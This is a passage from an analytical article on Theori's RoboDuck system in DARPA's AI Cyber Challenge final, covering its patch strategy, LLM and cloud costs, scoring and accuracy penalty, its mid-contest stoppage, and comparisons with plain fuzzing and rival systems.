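| Trail of Bits | No | Yes | No |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | After half the available time | No | Only for patches without a PoV |
| Shellphish | No | Yes | Yes, for 5 minutes |
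| 42-b3yond-6ug | No | Yes | No |
| Lacrosse | 30 minutes before the deadline | No | No |

Of the three teams that took this risk, Theori was willing to submit earliest. Submitting early preserved more of a correct patch's value but gave RoboDuck less time to discover that a patch was wrong. If RoboDuck later found a PoV, it linked it to the patch in a bundle for extra points. The system described in All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain did not do this.

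A minimal patch set is the smallest group of patches that stops every known PoV. Suppose patch A stops the first and second PoVs, patch B stops only the second, and patch C stops the third. A and C are enough, so a CRS using this method submits them and holds back B, because submitting B as well would lower its accuracy. RoboDuck uses its patches to group crashes, which catches some duplicates, but it never calculates which patches it can leave out.

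Fuzzing a patched program can reveal that the patch blocks only one way to trigger a bug. This check would have been useful in the contest, where each patch also had to stop rival teams' PoVs. But fuzzing can expose a bad patch only if the fuzzer can trigger the bug. Many hours of fuzzing had failed to trigger the FreeRDP overflow in the unpatched program, so any patch for it would probably have passed five minutes of fuzzing.

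The lack of a minimal patch set was probably the more harmful omission. Fewer than a third of RoboDuck's patches in the final were accurate, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

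## What did RoboDuck cost, and how well did it perform?

RoboDuck spent about $31,800 in the final, less than a quarter of its allowance, and finished third with 210.7 points. It would have finished second without its inaccurate submissions. It also stopped scoring after the fourth of seven phases, so the result is a poor measure of what the design could do.

### The models

RoboDuck reads a configuration file that assigns a model to each agent, with a default for any agent the file leaves out. Theori's posts name the models for some of the jobs, and Zhang and colleagues identify the model families used for patching:

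| Job | Models |
|---|---|
| Write PoVs | Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, in parallel |
| Investigate bug candidates | o4-mini |
| Write inputs for blocked paths (Branch Flipper) | Claude Sonnet 3.5, in Theori's tests |
| Write patches | OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini |
| Read a full codebase | Two models in each mode, which the posts do not name |

*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that Carney, the contest's programme manager, showed at the awards ceremony, lists Theori's top three models as o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. This is consistent with RoboDuck's spending: $8,200 on OpenAI's models, $3,100 on Anthropic's and $200 on Google's.

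### The bill

The rules allowed each team $85,000 for Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 for LLMs. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) mentions LLM credits of $50,000 per team from each of three AI companies, but describes them as support for developing the systems, so the extra money was probably for work before the scored round.

No team used up either allowance. The table compares RoboDuck with the two systems that beat it, Trail of Bits' Buttercup and Team Atlanta's Atlantis, using Zhang and colleagues' figures:

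| System | Cloud | LLMs | Total | Points | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDuck | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | 210.7 | 6.6 |
| Buttercup | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | 219.4 | 5.5 |
| Atlantis | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | 392.8 | 3.8 |

Theori's RoboDuck scored the most points per dollar of all seven finalists. Trail of Bits (2025) put the cost per point at $151 for RoboDuck, $181 for its own system and $263 for Team Atlanta's Atlantis. But spending didn't affect the score, so teams had little reason to economise, and it made sense for Team Atlanta to spend $71,500 more than Theori for 182 more points.

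Nearly two thirds of RoboDuck's bill went on cloud machines, which is a little surprising for such an LLM-centred system. RoboDuck spent only about half as much on LLMs as Buttercup, whose designers avoided expensive reasoning models. RoboDuck's early stop doesn't explain the difference, because Buttercup stopped scoring a phase before RoboDuck did.

Stopping early probably didn't make RoboDuck look more efficient than it was, because it lowered the score as well as the bill. If RoboDuck had kept running and spent money on LLMs at the same average rate per phase, its LLM bill would have been about $20,000. Assuming the cloud bill stayed the same, since the number of hosts was fixed, the total would have been about $40,000. To maintain its 6.6 points per $1,000, RoboDuck would have needed about 57 more points across the last three phases. It had averaged 53 points per phase in the first four.

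Carney gave Theori the "Thrifty" award for spending the least per patched vulnerability. RoboDuck's 20 accurate patches averaged about $1,600 each, against about $2,100 for Buttercup's 19. The $1,600 is RoboDuck's total bill divided by its number of patches, so it includes bug hunting, failed attempts and idle machines, and is a better guide to the real cost than the $4.25 for the FreeRDP PoV.

Theori warns anyone running the code outside the contest that the system "can easily spend $1,000 or more in under an hour" and suggests cheaper models for testing. RoboDuck's LLM spending averaged only about $80 an hour over the final round, so the warning must refer to busy periods, when many agents run at once.

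### The score

RoboDuck found 34 vulnerabilities, according to Theori (2025), and 20 of its patches were accurate. Buttercup found 28 and patched 19. DARPA reports that the seven teams together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. Some early coverage gives a lower success rate because DARPA first put the number of planted vulnerabilities at 70. Theori's count of 34 includes bugs that the organisers had not planted, so RoboDuck's success rate is not 34 out of 63.

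The teams had reported 18 of these unplanted bugs by the awards ceremony, 12 of them in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. RoboDuck found the most in Java, while Atlantis found the most overall.

RoboDuck also had the highest score for Java PoVs, with 31.6 points, even though its conventional static analyser didn't work on Java. Its bug candidates came from LLMs and a basic fuzzer instead. All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, which used a similar mix of methods, came second with 29.7 points. RoboDuck's lead over Atlantis, which scored 27.0, is less impressive because a fault stopped Atlantis from working on the Java challenges based on Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office files. Those challenges contained 7 of the 23 planted Java vulnerabilities. One PoV was worth up to two points, so Atlantis could have taken the lead by finding three of those seven.

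RoboDuck's accurate patches earned an average of 5.5 out of a possible 6 points before the accuracy penalty, so most of them arrived early. But Atlantis had the same average even though it waited for a PoV before patching, so starting patches before it had one gave RoboDuck no obvious advantage in speed.

### How inaccurate submissions cost RoboDuck second place

Without the accuracy multiplier, RoboDuck would have finished ahead of Buttercup. Carney's slides give the points in each category before the penalty:

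| | RoboDuck | Buttercup | Atlantis |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoVs | 58.1 | 52.5 | 79.7 |
| Patches | 110.3 | 101.2 | 171.1 |
| SARIF reports | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Bundles | 53.6 | 65.3 | 136.4 |
| Total before penalty | 227.0 | 220.0 | 393.2 |
| Accuracy penalty | −16.3 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Final score | 210.7 | 219.4 | 392.8 |

RoboDuck led Buttercup by 7 points before the penalty and trailed by 8.7 after it. Second prize was $3 million and third prize $1.5 million, so the penalty cost Theori $1.5 million. RoboDuck would have kept second place if the penalty had been a little less than half as large.

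Of the 55 PoVs that counted towards RoboDuck's accuracy, 34 (61.8%) were correct, compared with 20 of its 63 patches (31.7%). Many of the 43 inaccurate patches may have been duplicates rather than bad fixes.

The PoV failures are harder to explain, because RoboDuck tests each PoV before submitting it. The 21 that failed presumably crashed the program on Theori's machines but did not meet the organisers' criteria. Buttercup and Atlantis had PoV accuracies of 90% and 100%, which suggests the problem was avoidable.

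Zhang and colleagues found that most of RoboDuck's wrong submissions came in bursts on a few challenges, which made the penalty worse. Suppose a CRS makes five accurate submissions on each of ten challenges, worth 20 points in total per challenge, and 40 wrong submissions overall. If the wrong submissions are spread evenly, it loses about 8 points. If they all fall on one challenge, it loses about 12. Capping the number of patches per challenge would limit the loss and could still let the system take a few risks elsewhere.

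But a stricter policy might also have blocked some of the 20 accurate patches. RoboDuck's lead before the penalty was only slightly more than the value of one early patch, so Theori had little room to be more cautious.

### Why did RoboDuck stop?

The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. RoboDuck was competitive at first but gained almost nothing after the fourth phase. No one has established why. The teams chose which logs to send to the organisers, and Zhang and colleagues found these logs too incomplete to identify the cause.

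Their main hypothesis concerns disk space. A Wireshark challenge in the third phase had 47 harnesses, each taking up about 20.9 gigabytes once compiled, or nearly a terabyte in total. That could crash a system that doesn't manage its disks carefully, and RoboDuck may have been especially vulnerable because it stores so many builds of each project.

Zhang and colleagues also noticed that RoboDuck was still making LLM calls for a first-phase challenge during the third phase. It had apparently not cleaned up after the earlier challenge, and the leftover work could have worsened any shortage of resources. RoboDuck continued to score in the fourth phase, after the Wireshark challenge had arrived, which doesn't perfectly fit the disk-space explanation. If disk space was the problem, the disks probably filled gradually.

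Theori didn't mention the stoppage in the three posts about the system that it published on the day of the results. But in CTF Radiooo's *Theori's AIxCC Final Submission* (2025), an interview from before the results, two team members had discussed how brittle the system might be and the importance of testing it.

The stoppage probably hurt RoboDuck most in C. Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and the Linux system manager systemd contained 21 of the 40 planted C vulnerabilities, and the organisers released these projects between the third and seventh phases. Most of the 21 were easy to trigger, because the projects were meant to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. RoboDuck earned 22.7 points for C PoVs, while Atlantis earned 52.6.

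If RoboDuck had kept up its average of 53 points per phase, it would have finished with about 370, a little behind Atlantis. This estimate is rough because the phases differed in content and RoboDuck may already have been having problems in the fourth. Other systems had serious faults too. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory and never recovered, and 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a submission bug. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast about the contest, Carney said that the scoreboard was an accurate record of performance in the final but not of the teams' capability.

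### Would plain fuzzing have done as well?

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the planted vulnerabilities a fuzzer could find without help from LLMs. They fuzzed each harness that could reach a planted vulnerability, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours. They did this three times and counted a vulnerability as found if any run triggered it.

| Language | Planted vulnerabilities | Found by plain fuzzing | Found only by the finalists |
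|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 |

It is a coincidence that this figure of 34 equals the number of vulnerabilities that RoboDuck found. The figure favours fuzzing, because the researchers knew which harnesses to run, whereas a CRS in the contest had to divide its machines among 301 harnesses, most of which led to no planted vulnerability. However, longer runs or better starting inputs might have found more.

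Java was harder for the fuzzer because Java programs often take highly structured inputs such as XML, and OSS-Fuzz supplied poorer starting inputs for them. Many of the Java bugs also made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

The 22 vulnerabilities that only the finalists found are better evidence for LLMs. Fifteen were in delta-mode challenges, in which the code change shows roughly where to look. Some required an input that still made sense after the program decompressed it or decoded its web address, and others required a valid PDF or spreadsheet. An LLM can work out such requirements by reading the code.

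Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 of these vulnerabilities. RoboDuck was one of three that added little to basic fuzzing except LLMs, so its LLM components were very probably responsible for its share. But we can't tell from the results whether that was due to the PoV producers, Branch Flipper or another component. Separating their effects would require running RoboDuck with one component switched off at a time, and Zhang and colleagues did not run this kind of test on any system.

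Tyler Nighswander, who led Theori's team, told reporters that RoboDuck would still function without its non-AI parts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. He may be right, but nobody has published a score for such a version. RoboDuck's third-place finish doesn't confirm it either, because Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied plain fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three. The Java results are stronger evidence for Theori's approach than the overall ranking is.

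This study is not a neutral source. Members of Team Atlanta, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse helped write it, as did staff of Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest. Team Atlanta also helped pay for the work, and the fuzzing experiment used a component of its system. No one from Theori is an author, although Nighswander gave feedback. These ties matter little for the scores, which agree with DARPA's, but more for judgements such as the description of Theori's strategy as aggressive, and for the explanations of why RoboDuck stopped.

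### After the final

Theori released RoboDuck's code on the day of the results, as the contest required. Some parts of the code depend on files that only Theori can access. Theori said from the start that it would not fix bugs or add features, and it made the repository read-only in February 2026. Trail of Bits, by contrast, also released a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop.

Theori put its effort into a commercial product, Xint Code. Theori's *Announcing Xint Code* (2025) says it examines source code, configuration files and compiled programs without a harness. The company reports that Xint Code found critical vulnerabilities in the databases Redis, PostgreSQL and MariaDB without human help, and beat every human team in the database category of ZeroDay Cloud, a hacking contest. Xint Code went on sale in March 2026. Help Net Security's *Theori brings Xint Code to market for large-scale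 AI code security analysis* (2026) reports that it can analyse millions of lines of code in under 12 hours.

These are mostly Theori's own claims, but some of the later findings have outside support. In April 2026 Theori announced a critical flaw in CPython, the standard version of the Python language, and said finding, assessing and fixing it took less than 45 minutes of human work. In July, Xint, Theori's brand for the tool, described three high-severity Android bugs that Google has since patched.

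In a press release, Theori calls Xint Code the same technology that it used in AIxCC. It can't be quite the same system, because RoboDuck, unlike Xint Code, needed a harness to confirm that a bug was real. Since Theori changed the software as well as the models, Xint Code's success doesn't test the company's original bet that a system built on LLMs would improve automatically as the models did.

A direct test would run the 2025 code on the same challenges with newer models and change nothing else. Much of what this requires is public. AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* includes the challenges, the contest software, the scoring pipeline and a system for benchmarking models. Theori's release includes a script that can replay a practice round, and switching models mostly requires editing the configuration file.

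The results would still need careful interpretation, because the planted vulnerabilities are no longer secret and a newer model's training data may include them. RoboDuck might also stop partway through again, whatever models it used, unless someone first found and fixed the fault.

RoboDuck's instructions suit the models of 2025, and a newer model might need different ones to perform at its best. Theori found that models are "not completely interchangeable" and that each needs its own adjustments to prompts and tools. Claude models, for example, could follow prompts with many rules.
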